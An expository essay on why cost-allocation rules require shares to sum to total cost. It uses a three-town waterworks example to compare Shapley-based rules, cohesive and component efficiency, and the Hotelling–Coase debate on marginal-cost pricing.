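# Efficiency in cost allocation: why shares must add up to the total cost, and what that rules out

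## The problem of dividing a joint cost

Cost allocation is the division of a shared expense among the parties that use what the money paid for. The question arises when one facility can serve several users for less than separate facilities would cost. Somebody has to decide how much each user pays, and much of the expense usually goes on things that more than one user needs. Economists, accountants and engineers often turn to cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can gain by acting together and how their members might divide the gain. Most of its rules for dividing costs are "efficient", which in this field means that the shares add up to exactly the total cost.

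The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams along the Tennessee River, faced an early, large-scale case of this problem. A 1933 Act made it responsible for allocating the costs of its multipurpose projects. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, an official review of the agency's costs and benefits, it had to work out how much of the cost of the Muscle Shoals Project and Norris Dam to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defense and hydroelectric power. The same dam holds back floods and drives turbines, so nobody can measure which part of it belongs to electricity. The "users" here are purposes, but the mathematics is the same.

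The cost of an airport runway has a simpler structure. A runway long enough for the largest plane can take every smaller one at no extra cost, so serving a group of planes costs the same as serving its largest member. Littlechild and Owen (1973) used this property in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* to compute the Shapley value, a rule that charges each user an average of what it adds to the cost. Thomson (2014) points out in *Cost allocation and airport problems* that ranchers along an irrigation ditch are in the same position as the airlines, because the rancher farthest from the headgate needs the whole ditch maintained and the nearest needs only the first stretch. Businesses that share a building's lighting or security and close at different hours are also in this position.

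Inside a company, the users are departments. *An Application of Game Theory* (Lemaire, 1984) describes a Belgian insurer with three lines of business (life, fire and accident) that could assign only 57% of its operating costs directly to a single line. Its accountants divided the rest using formulas: heating by floor area, advertising by premium income, and the training center in equal thirds. They thought errors were harmless because overcharging one line only moves profit to another. Lemaire disagrees, and cites a manager who noticed that the company's formula made it cheaper to have policies printed outside. The manager's division saved money, but the company kept paying for its own printing department.

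### Three towns and one waterworks

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) gives an invented example small enough to check by hand. Three neighboring towns, A, B and C, need more water. Each can build its own waterworks, or they can build together. The amount of water each town will get is fixed in advance, so the only question is how much each town pays.

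N is the set of all users, which game theorists call the grand coalition, and S is any group drawn from N. The cost function c gives, for every group S, the least cost c(S) of providing the same service to its members, regardless of how the others are served. For example, town B lies between A and C, so a joint plant for A and C would be expensive. The cheapest way to serve that pair is to build two separate plants, so c({A, C}) = 6.5 + 1.5 = 8.0.

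A user's stand-alone cost is what it would pay if it provided the service for itself. Subtracting a group's cost from the sum of its members' stand-alone costs gives what the group saves by acting jointly:

v(S) = (sum of c(i) over the members i of S) − c(S)

The function v is the savings game. For the three towns, in millions of dollars, the figures are these:

| Group | Cost c(S) | Sum of stand-alone costs | Savings v(S) |
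|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 10.3 | 10.7 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| B and C | 5.3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 10.6 | 12.2 | 1.6 |

The three towns should build together because every other arrangement costs more. Most of the saving requires all three to take part, and no group saves anything without B.

Real cost functions are much harder to obtain. Three users form seven possible groups, but the number roughly doubles with every user added. Young and colleagues also studied 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden, which could have formed 262,143 groups. They merged the municipalities into six clusters, which left 63 groups, and estimated each group's cost from standard engineering formulas. They also had to decide which costs to include in c. They left out local distribution because pipes inside a town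 cost about the same whoever supplies the water. They admit that the line is blurry, because the pumping a town needs can depend on the pressure at which the shared network delivers water.

### Two natural charges that miss the bill

The joint works for towns A, B and C will cost 10.6. If each town pays its stand-alone cost, the project collects 12.2, which is 1.6 too much, and the towns lose the entire saving that made cooperation worthwhile.

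Or suppose each town pays only the cost it adds. Serving all three costs 10.6 and serving A and C costs 8.0, so including B adds 2.6. This difference, c(N) minus the cost of serving the other towns, is B's marginal cost, which water engineers call its separable cost. The same subtraction gives 5.3 for A and 0.3 for C. The charges add up to 8.2, leaving 2.4 of the total cost uncovered.

The gap can be far wider. In one of Thomson's examples, four airlines need runways costing 2, 3, 6 and 7. Their stand-alone costs add up to 18, while the shared runway costs 7. Removing any of the three smaller airlines saves nothing, and removing the largest saves 1, so the marginal costs add up to 1. In the Swedish study, the clusters' stand-alone costs added up to 108.61 million kronor and their marginal costs to 61.38 million, while the joint cost was 83.82 million.

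A marginal cost can be negative. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, describe a network in which three consumers connect to a central supplier, and a line to one consumer can run on to the next. Connecting all three costs 100. Connecting only the second and third costs 110, because the first consumer's site is a cheap junction for the other two. The first consumer's marginal cost is therefore −10, and a supplier who charged marginal costs would have to pay that consumer to join.

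### Subadditive and submodular costs

Two properties of the cost function explain why one set of charges overshoots and the other falls short.

Costs are subadditive when any two groups S and T with no member in common pay no more together than apart: c(S) + c(T) ≥ c(S ∪ T). This almost follows from the definition of c, because a joint plan for S and T may consist of their two separate plans. In the example, A and B pay 10.3 together and 10.7 apart, B and C pay 5.3 and 5.7, and A and C pay 8.0 either way. The full works at 10.6 costs less than any split into a pair and a single town (11.8 if A or C stays out, 12.2 if B does). Subadditivity guarantees that stand-alone charges cover the total cost, and they exceed it if cooperation saves anything.

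Submodularity is a stronger condition. Costs are submodular when adding a user never costs more in a larger group than in a smaller one. In symbols, if every member of S also belongs to T, and user i belongs to neither, then

c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ≥ c(T ∪ {i}) − c(T)

Joining a group becomes cheaper as the group gains members, an effect Lemaire calls "snow-balling". We can check whether this holds for the towns by computing how much each one adds to the cost of every group it could join.

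| Town | Joining nobody | Joining one other town | Joining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.1 (with B), 6.5 (with C) | 5.3 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.8 (with A), 3.8 (with C) | 2.6 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 (with A), 1.1 (with B) | 0.3 |

No figure rises from left to right, so the costs are submodular. The left-hand column holds the stand-alone costs and the right-hand column the marginal costs. Charging each town its marginal cost leaves a shortfall because it treats every town as the last to join, when joining is cheapest, and only one of the three can be last. Stand-alone charges make the opposite mistake by treating every town as the first to join.

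The literature uses opposite terms for submodular cost games. *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025) uses "concave" and defines these games by an equivalent inequality, c(S) + c(T) ≥ c(S ∪ T) + c(S ∩ T), where the groups S and T may overlap. Tijs and Driessen, like Lemaire, call the same games "convex".

Costs are often submodular where there are economies of scale, but not always. If each taxi holds two passengers and costs 1, a second passenger adds nothing to the total cost, but a third adds 1 because another taxi is needed. These costs are subadditive but not submodular. With three passengers, each adds 1 to the cost of serving the other two, so the marginal costs add up to 3, which is more than the total cost of 2.

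The Swedish figures fail the test too. Adding the cluster around Malmö to two of its neighbors costs 19.59 million kronor, but adding it to the same two plus the city of Lund costs 20.81 million, because once Lund has joined, the cheapest plan leaves Malmö's cluster to supply itself. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) studies electricity consumers who pool their imbalances, the gaps between the power they scheduled and the power they used. Its cost game is not submodular either. This seems natural, because a consumer who draws too much power reduces the imbalance of a group that draws too little, but creates one in a larger group that is already in balance.

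### Dividing by headcount, and what a rule has to do

A much simpler way to split the 10.6 million dollars is to ignore the cost function and divide by population. IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a plain-language report from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, gives the towns 100,000, 40,000 and 10,000 inhabitants. Town A has two thirds of the people and would pay 7.07 million, B would pay 2.83 million and C 0.71 million. Apart from rounding, these shares add up to the total cost. But A could build its own works for 6.5 million, so it would pay over half a million more by cooperating than by building alone.

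Other simple rules do no better. Dividing the cost in proportion to water use raises A's share to 7.42 million, since A has more industry and commerce and uses more water per head. Equal shares would be 3.53 million each, more than twice what the small user C would pay alone. Young and colleagues argue that all of these rules ignore what the users could do without one another, which is the information c contains.

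People still use such yardsticks. The Swedish planners allocated the cost by population, although on the study's figures this would charge the Malmö cluster 34.22 million kronor for water it could supply to itself for 20.81 million. Population is at least easy to agree on, and the data for anything more refined were poor. The IIASA report concedes that a simple population formula may have been the best practicable choice.

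An allocation rule is a formula that assigns every user a share for every possible cost function. It is harder to find than a one-off settlement among three mayors, because the same formula has to work for runways, ditches and the waterworks, whatever its final cost. Tijs and Driessen doubt that theory can ever identify the best rule. They compare the choice to picking a statistical test, where one lists the properties one wants, finds that no test has them all, and sets priorities.

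One property comes near the top of almost every such list. If xᵢ is the share of user i, then the shares of all the users in N must satisfy

sum of xᵢ = c(N)

For the towns, this means that A, B and C must together pay 10.6 million. Equivalently, if each town's gain is its stand-alone cost minus its share, the three gains must add up to 1.6 million. Tijs and Driessen treat this requirement as a property that a rule may have or lack, and call a rule that has it efficient. Thomson makes it part of the definition of an allocation, so a list of charges with any other total does not count as one.

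## What efficiency means here, and what it is confused with

An efficient allocation rule must collect the exact total in every case, not only the 10.6 million dollars for the three towns. Write fᵢ(N, c) for the share that a rule f assigns to user i. The rule is efficient when

sum of fᵢ(N, c) over all i in N = c(N), for every set of users N and every cost function c

A rule for dividing gains is efficient when its shares of every savings game v add up to v(N).

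A rule is efficient only if its shares add up to the total cost in every case. When no group can save by joining forces, stand-alone charges add up to the total, and so do marginal costs. Neither rule is efficient, because their charges don't add up to the total in other cases, including that of the towns.

The requirement is weak in another respect, since it fixes only the total. Town A could pay the whole 10.6 million, or it could pay 20 million while B and C received 4.7 million each, and the shares would still be efficient. Any two of the three shares can take any value as long as the third makes up the difference.

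### Shapley's condition on carriers

Textbooks now usually list efficiency as a separate axiom. When the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), he used three axioms, one of which combined efficiency with another requirement.

That axiom concerns "carriers". A set T of users is a carrier of a game v if v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every group S. In other words, removing the users outside T from a group never changes what the group is worth, so a carrier holds every user who matters and perhaps some who don't. As Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an encyclopedia entry, states the axiom, every carrier T must satisfy

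sum of φᵢ(v) over all i in T = v(T)

where φᵢ(v) is user i's share. The same condition works for costs, with c in place of v.

Suppose a village, D, has its own spring and adds nothing to the cost of any group. Game theorists call such a user a null user. The towns A, B and C are then a carrier, and so is the full set of four, because the set of all users is always a carrier. Serving either set costs 10.6 million. The axiom therefore requires A, B and C to pay 10.6 million between them and all four users to pay the same total, so D pays nothing.

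Conversely, suppose an efficient rule charges null users nothing. Everyone outside a carrier T is a null user, so the members of T pay all of c(N), which equals c(T). Shapley's axiom is therefore equivalent to two modern axioms taken together, efficiency and the null-user condition. Sobolev calls the combined condition "efficiency", using the word more broadly than most authors do.

Separating the two parts lets a theorist drop one and keep the other. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) dropped the requirement that shares add up to the total and asked which rules remain. They kept a condition closely related to the one on null users. They call a carrier a "support".

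### Pareto optimality: nothing wasted

Dubey and colleagues write "efficiency, or Pareto optimality" as if the two were the same. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. This definition doesn't involve a total, and it matches efficiency only under two conditions.

The first is that acting together must be the cheapest plan. If it is, charges that cover the cost of a plan add up to at least c(N). If they add up to more, refunding the surplus equally would leave every user better off, so the charges are not Pareto optimal. If they add up to exactly c(N), one user's bill can fall only if another's rises. So among charges that cover the cost, the Pareto optimal ones are exactly the efficient ones.

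The second condition is that users can transfer what they are dividing to one another, as they can with money. Shapley's paper lists "that utility is objective and transferable" among its inherited assumptions. This assumption is easy to accept for a shared water bill, but it fails in some other problems.

Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division by Contribution*, describe a funding agency with 200,000 dollars for five research proposals. Each proposal can use at most 100,000 dollars. A thousand dollars produces 10 units of social benefit in the first proposal, 3.1 in the second, 3 in the third, 2 in the fourth and 1 in the fifth. The agency gets the most benefit, 1,310 units, by funding the first two in full. The Shapley values of the five proposals are about 857, 167, 157, 90 and 40, which add up to the same 1,310 before rounding.

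If the benefit were money, the agency could deliver these shares by funding the first two proposals in full and transferring about 143 units from each to the other three. But social impact can't be transferred between research projects, so each proposal would need enough funding to produce its own share, which would take about 277,000 dollars. The best the agency can do for all five at once is to give each at least 72.2% of its Shapley value, for a total benefit of about 947 units.

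This compromise is Pareto optimal because the whole budget is in use, so one proposal can gain only if another loses. But the total benefit is 363 units short of 1,310. Only one allocation reaches that total, and it gives three of the proposals nothing. Without transfers, requiring the full total would therefore leave only one possible division, whereas the towns can meet the same requirement with many divisions.

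The shortfall can also grow with the number of claimants. Bei and colleagues prove that, when extra resources bring diminishing returns, the fraction of the Shapley value that an allocation can guarantee to everyone shrinks in the worst case roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of claimants. They therefore treat the Shapley value as a benchmark to approach. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, recounts that Shapley extended the value to games without transfers in 1969.

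### Economic efficiency and budget balance

Bei and colleagues, like most economists, call an allocation "efficient" if it maximizes social welfare, the sum of everyone's benefits. When a service costs money, economic efficiency means serving the set of users for which total benefit minus cost is greatest. It therefore depends on what the service is worth to each user, which the cost function doesn't include.

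This issue has not come up so far for the three towns because the amounts of water were fixed in advance. Suppose instead that the water is worth 10 million dollars to A, 10 million to B and only 0.2 million to C. Serving all three yields a net benefit of 20.2 − 10.6 = 9.6 million. Serving only A and B yields 20 − 10.3 = 9.7 million, so economic efficiency requires leaving C out. A rule that divides the 10.6 million exactly is still efficient in the cost-allocation sense, even though serving C adds 0.3 million to the cost and provides water worth only 0.2 million.

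A planner can also supply the right towns with water but fail to recover the full cost. Suppose the planner correctly serves only A and B, and charges each what it adds to the other's cost, 6.1 million for A and 3.8 million for B. These charges leave 0.4 million of the 10.3 million bill unpaid.

Budget balance is much closer to efficiency. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises procedures for people who hold private information. Such a procedure often has to decide whom to serve as well as what to charge. If it serves the set S, budget balance requires

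sum of payments = c(S)

In the last example, A and B would have to pay 10.3 million between them. This is the efficiency equation with S in place of N, so the two requirements are the same if the procedure always serves everybody. Otherwise the set S, and therefore the total cost, depends on what users say the service is worth to them. They may then have a reason to lie, which makes it hard to achieve budget balance and economic efficiency together.

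### When acting together costs more

If the joint waterworks cost 12.0 million dollars instead of 10.6 million, and every other figure stayed the same, it would still be cheaper than three separate plants. But two plants would cost only 11.8 million, whether B shared one with A or with C. Efficiency, taken literally, would still require the towns to pay 12.0 million, which is 0.2 million more than they need to spend.

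If a joint plan may consist of separate plants, costs are subadditive almost by definition. A figure of 12.0 therefore makes sense only if acting together involves something more, such as a single plant or a regional authority with its own overheads. Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, give several reasons why it might: acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or it may change how people behave. For example, two farmers who merge their farms and share the proceeds might both work less carefully and produce less than they did apart.

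Production costs can have the same effect. In *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019) consider three users who need 1, 2 and 3 units of a good. A plant that makes q units costs 0.15q² + 2q + 2, so each plant has a fixed cost of 2 and each additional unit costs more than the last. One plant for everybody costs 19.4, and a separate plant for each user costs 20.1 in total. The cheapest plan uses two plants, one for the first two users and one for the third, and costs 18.7.

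For the towns, the Shapley value divides the 12.0 million into 6.5 for A, 4.0 for B and 1.5 for C. A and C gain nothing from cooperating, since they would pay the same amounts alone. Dividing the 11.8 million cost of the cheapest plan in the same way gives about 6.43, 3.93 and 1.43, so each town pays about 67,000 dollars less. The first set of shares is therefore not Pareto optimal, even though it adds up to c(N).

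Whether this is a fault in the rule depends on whether the towns are free to split up. If a law requires them to build a single plant, the bill will be 12.0 million and somebody has to pay it. If they are free to split up, the 12.0 million that the rule divides among them includes 0.2 million of waste.

### Cohesive efficiency: dividing the cost of the best plan

Béal, Casajus, Rémila and Solal imagine an impartial planner who can reorganize the users before dividing anything. They replace efficiency with what they call cohesive efficiency. A partition of N is a way of splitting the users into separate groups, with everyone in exactly one group. For costs, the new requirement is

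sum of fᵢ(N, c) over all i in N = the lowest total cost of any partition of N

Keeping everyone together is also a partition. When it is the cheapest partition, as in the original example, where it costs 10.6 million, cohesive efficiency and ordinary efficiency require the same total.

Changing the total affects the theory of the Shapley value differently depending on which of the value's other properties one wants to keep. One such property, "balanced contributions", requires that, for any two users, the departure of the first would change the second's share by as much as the departure of the second would change the first's. In 1980 the economist Roger Myerson proved that only the Shapley value satisfies both this condition and efficiency. Béal and colleagues show that, likewise, exactly one rule satisfies both balanced contributions and cohesive efficiency. That rule is the Shapley value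 calculated after replacing the cost of every group with the cost of the cheapest way to split that group up.

The towns' shares of the 11.8 million illustrate the condition. If C left, A and B would share a 10.3 million plant and A would pay 6.3 million, so C's presence costs A about 0.13 million. If A left, C would share a plant with B and pay 1.3 million, so A's presence costs C the same amount. Each raises the other's share because they are rivals for B's partnership.

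There is only one such rule. If the shares in every smaller group are known, balanced contributions determines the difference between any two users' shares in the full group, and the required total then determines the shares themselves. The same argument works for any required total, so this uniqueness property of the Shapley value doesn't depend on efficiency in particular.

Béal and colleagues prove that cohesive efficiency conflicts with additivity for any fixed set of two or more users. Additivity, one of the conditions in the best-known characterization of the Shapley value, requires that dividing two games separately and adding the shares give the same result as dividing their sum. For example, two towns might save 1 million by buying pipes together but lose 1 million by running a joint office. Cohesive efficiency distributes a gain of 1 million from the pipes and zero from the office,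 because the towns would keep separate offices. If the two games are added, joining forces brings a net gain of zero. The shares then add up to 1 million when the games are divided separately and to zero when they are combined, which violates additivity.

They also prove that, with three or more users, no rule satisfies both cohesive efficiency and strong monotonicity, the condition that a user's payoff must not fall when its contributions to groups rise. Using the planner's better total therefore rules out two properties that the ordinary Shapley value has.

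A second variant keeps the group figures unchanged, computes the ordinary Shapley value, and divides the best plan's savings equally among all users. For the towns this gives the same result, because c(N) is the only figure that needs correcting. The two variants differ when splitting up smaller groups would also lower their costs.

Béal and colleagues give such an example, in which three firms own the stations of a transport network. A group earns 8 minus the cost of the cheapest complete route it owns, so it gets credit for only one shipment. All three firms earn 6 as a single group, but 7 if the first works alone and the other two work together, because two shipments can then travel at once. The first and third firms also earn less as a pair (3) than apart (5). If every group's figure is raised to the most its members can earn, together or apart, the firms' Shapley values are about 3.33,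 1.33 and 2.33. Splitting the difference between 7 and 6 equally and adding it to the Shapley values from the original figures gives 3, 2 and 2.

Another drawback of the equal split is that it rewards users who contribute nothing. If village D joined the towns in the 12.0 million case, it would receive a quarter of the 0.2 million saving, or 50,000 dollars. Under the first variant, D would neither pay nor receive anything.

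### Component efficiency: each group pays its own bill

Under either variant, one group may have to pay part of another group's costs even though the two share no project. Suppose A and B build one plant and C builds another. Under the cohesive shares, A and B pay about $10.37 million for a plant that costs $10.3 million, and the extra $67,000 goes toward C's plant. C's claim to this money is that it could have been B's partner instead, which may not persuade A and B.

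Aumann and Dreze take the groups as given and rule out such payments. Their requirement, which they call "relative efficiency" and later authors call component efficiency, is

sum of fᵢ over all i in B = c(B), for every group B that actually forms

Aumann and Drèze prove that only one rule makes each group's shares add up to that group's cost while also satisfying additivity, the null-user condition and equal treatment of interchangeable users in the same group. The rule calculates the Shapley value for each group separately, as if the other groups did not exist. Economists now call it the Aumann–Drèze value.

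For the towns, with the joint works at 12.0 million, the results in millions of dollars are these:

| Town | Alone | Shapley shares of 12.0 | Cohesive shares of 11.8 | A and B build together | B and C build together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.43 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.93 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The plans in the last two columns have the same total cost, so looking for the cheapest plan doesn't determine which one should apply. A and C each want to build with B, and B pays 4.0 million either way. This is a little odd, because in real negotiations B could use the competing offers to bargain for a lower share, but the Aumann–Drèze value ignores everything outside the group. Aumann and Drèze acknowledge this, and show that outside opportunities do affect the other solution concepts they study.

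Component efficiency also doesn't guarantee that players form the groups that earn the most in total. In one of their examples, each of three players earns nothing alone, any pair earns 8, and all three together earn 9. If two of them meet without the third, they will probably take the 8 and have 4 each, since inviting the third would presumably leave everyone with 3. The shares of 4, 4 and 0 are component efficient, but they add up to 1 less than the three could earn together.

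Myerson (1977), in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, derives the groups from a network whose links join pairs of users. Users can cooperate only if a chain of links connects them. Each connected part of the network, called a component, divides its own cost or worth among its members. Myerson adds a fairness condition that creating a link must change the shares of the two users it joins by the same amount. The Myerson value is the only rule that meets both requirements. It is the Shapley value of a game in which a disconnected group has the combined cost or worth of its connected parts.

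Suppose the joint works again cost 10.6 million and only A and B have a link. They pay 6.3 and 4.0 million for their own plant, and C pays 1.5 million alone, a total of 11.8 million. A new link between B and C connects all three towns and lowers the total to 10.6 million. The bills of B and C fall by the same amount, about 0.47 million each, as fairness requires. A saves about 0.27 million although it has no new link.

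When the network connects everyone, component efficiency is the same as efficiency. In a divided network, the choice between them depends on what the links stand for. Béal, Casajus and Huettner (2015), in *Efficient extensions of the Myerson value*, point out that links may strengthen users' bargaining positions without being necessary for cooperation. All three towns could then build the 10.6 million works even if only A and B had a link, and the rule would have to divide that amount. They show that only one efficient rule keeps Myerson's fairness condition and agrees with the Myerson value on connected networks. It starts from the Myerson shares and divides the difference between their sum and the total cost equally among the users. Here the shares exceed the total cost by 1.2 million, so each town's bill falls by 0.4 million, to 5.9 million for A, 3.6 million for B and 1.1 million for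 C.

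## Why the shares are required to equal the total cost

Efficiency, cohesive efficiency and component efficiency name different totals, but under each of them the payments must match some total exactly. The requirement usually enters the theory as an axiom or as part of a definition, with little argument. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. The users have to meet the bill themselves, so their shares add up to at least c(N).
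2. Nobody should collect more than the service costs, so the shares add up to at most c(N).
3. The shares are payments, as opposed to scores of how much each user matters.
4. The total stays the same however the users divide it.

If all four premises hold, the shares must add up to exactly c(N). The premises that the shares are payments and that the total is fixed are easy to overlook because they look like part of the set-up, but without them there is no definite sum of money for the shares to match. The three towns satisfy all four premises as the example stands, but each premise fails in some settings.

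### Letting taxpayers cover the deficit

A government could use taxes to cover the 2.4 million dollars that marginal-cost charges leave unpaid. In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation*, the American economist Harold Hotelling (1938) argued that governments should do this for whole industries. He built on the work of the French engineer Jules Dupuit and held that welfare is greatest when everything sells at marginal cost. Taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land could pay the fixed costs of power plants, railroads and waterworks. Hotelling thought economists had too uncritically accepted the maxim that "every tub must stand on its own bottom", meaning that each enterprise must cover its own costs. He called the toll bridges around New York "inefficient reversions".

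His marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, such as one more crossing of a bridge, whereas a town's marginal cost is the cost of adding the whole town. His reasoning is easier to follow with a price per unit. In the figures from Young and colleagues, the three towns use 20 million cubic meters of water a year, so raising 10.6 million dollars through a single price would require charging 53 cents per cubic meter. Suppose that supplying one more cubic meter costs only 10 cents. A household that values it at 30 cents won't buy it at 53 cents, although supplying it would have produced a net gain of 20 cents. The household would buy it at 10 cents, but if total use stayed at 20 million cubic meters, the waterworks would lose 8.6 million dollars a year, which taxpayers would have to cover.

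The argument does not apply when the amounts of water are fixed in advance, because then no price can deter anyone from using it. Hotelling thought that where people do respond to prices, the losses from charging more than marginal cost were extremely large. A year later, in *The Relation of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System*, he wrote that the principle had "revolutionary implications" for electric power and railways.

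In *The Marginal Cost Controversy* (1946), the British economist Ronald Coase replied that Hotelling and his allies had considered only one way of charging, a single price per unit. Coase imagined customers scattered around a central market, each on a separate road that serves no one else. A carrier can take any quantity down a road for the same cost. Suppose carriage costs 50 dollars and the goods cost 1 dollar a unit at the market. Hotelling's principle sets the price at 1 dollar a unit and has taxpayers cover the 50 dollars. Coase would charge the customer 50 dollars for carriage plus 1 dollar a unit. Additional units still sell at marginal cost, and the customer covers the whole cost of supply.

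The 50-dollar charge also prevents deliveries that are worth less than they cost. Suppose the goods are worth 30 dollars more to a customer than their price at the market. If carriage is free, the customer places an order, and the carrier uses 50 dollars' worth of resources to produce a benefit of 30 dollars. Under the two-part charge, the customer doesn't order. Supporters of the subsidy could answer that the government should estimate who would have paid the 50 dollars and serve only those people. Coase doubted that any government could do this accurately. He added that if it could, there would be little reason to have prices.

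Coase also thought that planners forecast better when they know that customers will later have to pay the full cost, and that seeing whether customers do pay it improves the next forecast. Hotelling had dismissed the question of whether an existing industry had been worth creating as "an interesting historical question". Coase replied that it is harder to decide whether to build new railroads if nobody knows whether the old ones were worth building.

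Even with perfect estimates, the subsidy would redistribute income, because customers who would have paid the 50 dollars get to keep it. Coase guessed that the largest gains would go to people in small towns that have some but not all public utilities. Remote households would get no service, because they would not have been willing to pay its full cost. City dwellers would gain little, because heavy use already keeps the average cost of their utilities close to the marginal cost.

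Hotelling had conceded that an income tax is partly a tax on effort, so it discourages work much as a price above marginal cost discourages buying. He preferred to tax land rents, inheritances and windfalls, but Coase objected that such taxes might not raise enough. In *The Theory of Public Utility Pricing and Its Application*, Coase (1970) later added that the case for the policy left out its probable effect on administration, which was to replace decentralized operations with state enterprise and centralized operations.

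Where a two-part charge is possible, I think it is fair to say that Coase has the better of this exchange, because

 it gives buyers the right price for additional units and leaves no deficit. The choice is harder where only a single price is practicable. Coase himself found no clear winner between a subsidy and a price equal to average cost. Torregrosa (1998), in *Financing a Nationalized Monopoly*, went further and showed in a model of the whole economy that a subsidy can beat average-cost pricing even when the tax that pays for it distorts people's choices.

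Coase's example also leaves out the central problem of cost allocation, how to divide a common cost, because each road serves only one customer. He made this assumption deliberately, and ended by asking whether taxes should pay for common costs or whether there is some basis for dividing them among consumers. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) points out, multi-part pricing doesn't avoid that problem. For the towns, the 2.4 million dollars that remains after subtracting marginal costs is a common cost of this kind.

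His test extends to a group, up to a point. If the three towns agree to pay 10.6 million between them, the works must be worth at least that much to them. If a government contributes 2.4 million, they might accept works worth only 8.2 million to them. A refusal to pay is much weaker evidence that the works aren't worth building. Suppose the water is worth 7 million dollars to A, 4 million to B and 1 million to C, or 12 million in all. The project is worth building, but C would refuse an equal share of 3.53 million. Requiring the shares to equal the total cost guards against building projects that aren't worth their cost, but a badly chosen division may prevent a worthwhile project from being built.

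A subsidy doesn't necessarily remove this requirement, either. If the government gives a fixed grant of 2.4 million dollars, the towns' shares must still add up to the remaining 8.2 million. The requirement disappears only if the government promises to cover whatever the towns don't pay, in which case shares of zero would be as acceptable as any others.

### Reserves, profit and what counts as cost

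Refunding the surplus from stand-alone charges would benefit every town at the expense of whoever holds the money. If a private operator runs the works, the surplus is income for its owners, so it isn't wasted. The objection to collecting too much therefore assumes that the collector has no claim to the surplus. This is reasonable for a joint agency that belongs to the towns, but less obviously so for a company.

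Sometimes the users want to collect more than they will spend this year. The towns might put aside 0.4 million dollars for repairs, which brings their payments to 11.0 million. It is simplest to count the reserve as a cost, so that the shares add up to 11.0 million. The stand-alone figures should then include reserves too, since a separate plant would also need repairs. Adding a reserve only to the cost of the joint works would understate the saving from cooperation.

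The profit that investors need in order to finance the plant is a cost, because they could have put their money elsewhere. Coase defines cost this way, as the value that the things used in production would have in another use or to another user. A higher return is harder to justify unless the operator contributes something the towns can't replace. For instance, if it owns the only suitable site, the towns save nothing without it. The natural remedy is to add the operator to N as a fourth party and divide the saving among all four, so that the shares add up exactly again.

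The total cost is harder to determine when it includes old investments. Hotelling objected to prices that include "interest on irrevocable and often hypothetical investments", and Coase set aside the proper return on past spending as a separate problem "of great intricacy". A water main laid thirty years ago may have no other use today, so using it costs almost nothing in Coase's sense, even though the company's books still show a debt to repay. Two competent accountants could therefore calculate quite different totals for the same network. Efficiency requires users to pay exactly the total cost, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that total.

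A company may even have several total costs. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, remarks that a company may want one set of books for the tax collector, another for stockholders and creditors, and a third for internal control. Its accountants want each set to balance, but the costs may differ between sets.

For pipes and power lines, a regulator usually sets the revenue that the network company may collect, including running costs, depreciation and a return on investment, and the company designs its charges to raise that amount. Sales rarely match the forecast, so many regulators correct for the difference later. If the waterworks had permission to collect 10.6 million dollars and a dry summer brought in 10.9 million, the next year's charges would be set to raise 0.3 million less. Payments therefore match the permitted total over several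 years rather than in each year.

Matching payments to actual spending gives a company little reason to spend less, because it can pass on every dollar. Some regulators therefore fix the permitted revenue in advance and let the company keep part of what it saves. Users then pay somewhat more than the service actually costs, but the regulators hope that this cost will be lower than it would otherwise have been.

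### Payments and measures of importance

So far the shares have been amounts that somebody has to pay, but the same formulas can also describe how much each user matters. In the opening paragraph of their paper, Dubey and colleagues call efficiency "a natural requirement" for fair division, but not for functions that describe the prospects of playing different roles in a game. They therefore study semivalues, rules that keep Shapley's other conditions without requiring the shares to add up to the total.

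A measure of the towns' importance need not add up to the total saving. One such measure is how much of the 1.6 million dollar saving would disappear if a given town withdrew. Without A, the other two towns would save 0.4 million, so 1.2 million would disappear. The loss would also be 1.2 million without C. Without B there would be no saving, so the full 1.6 million would disappear. These figures add up to 4.0 million, two and a half times the saving.

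The three figures are correct, even though they add up to 4.0 million dollars and the total saving is only 1.6 million. Each figure is the saving that would be lost if one town withdrew and the other two stayed. Most of the saving requires all three towns, so the same dollars are counted in every figure. Scaling the figures down to a total of 1.6 million would give B 0.64 million, which is not the amount that would be lost if B withdrew. But the original figures can't be used as payments, because the towns don't have 4.0 million dollars to distribute.

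Some figures in greenhouse gas accounting must also satisfy efficiency, with emissions in place of costs. When one facility makes several products, its owner may need to assign part of the emissions to each. Deloitte's *Allocating Emissions* quotes the rule of the GHG Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions reports, that the allocated amounts "should equal 100 percent of emissions from the system".

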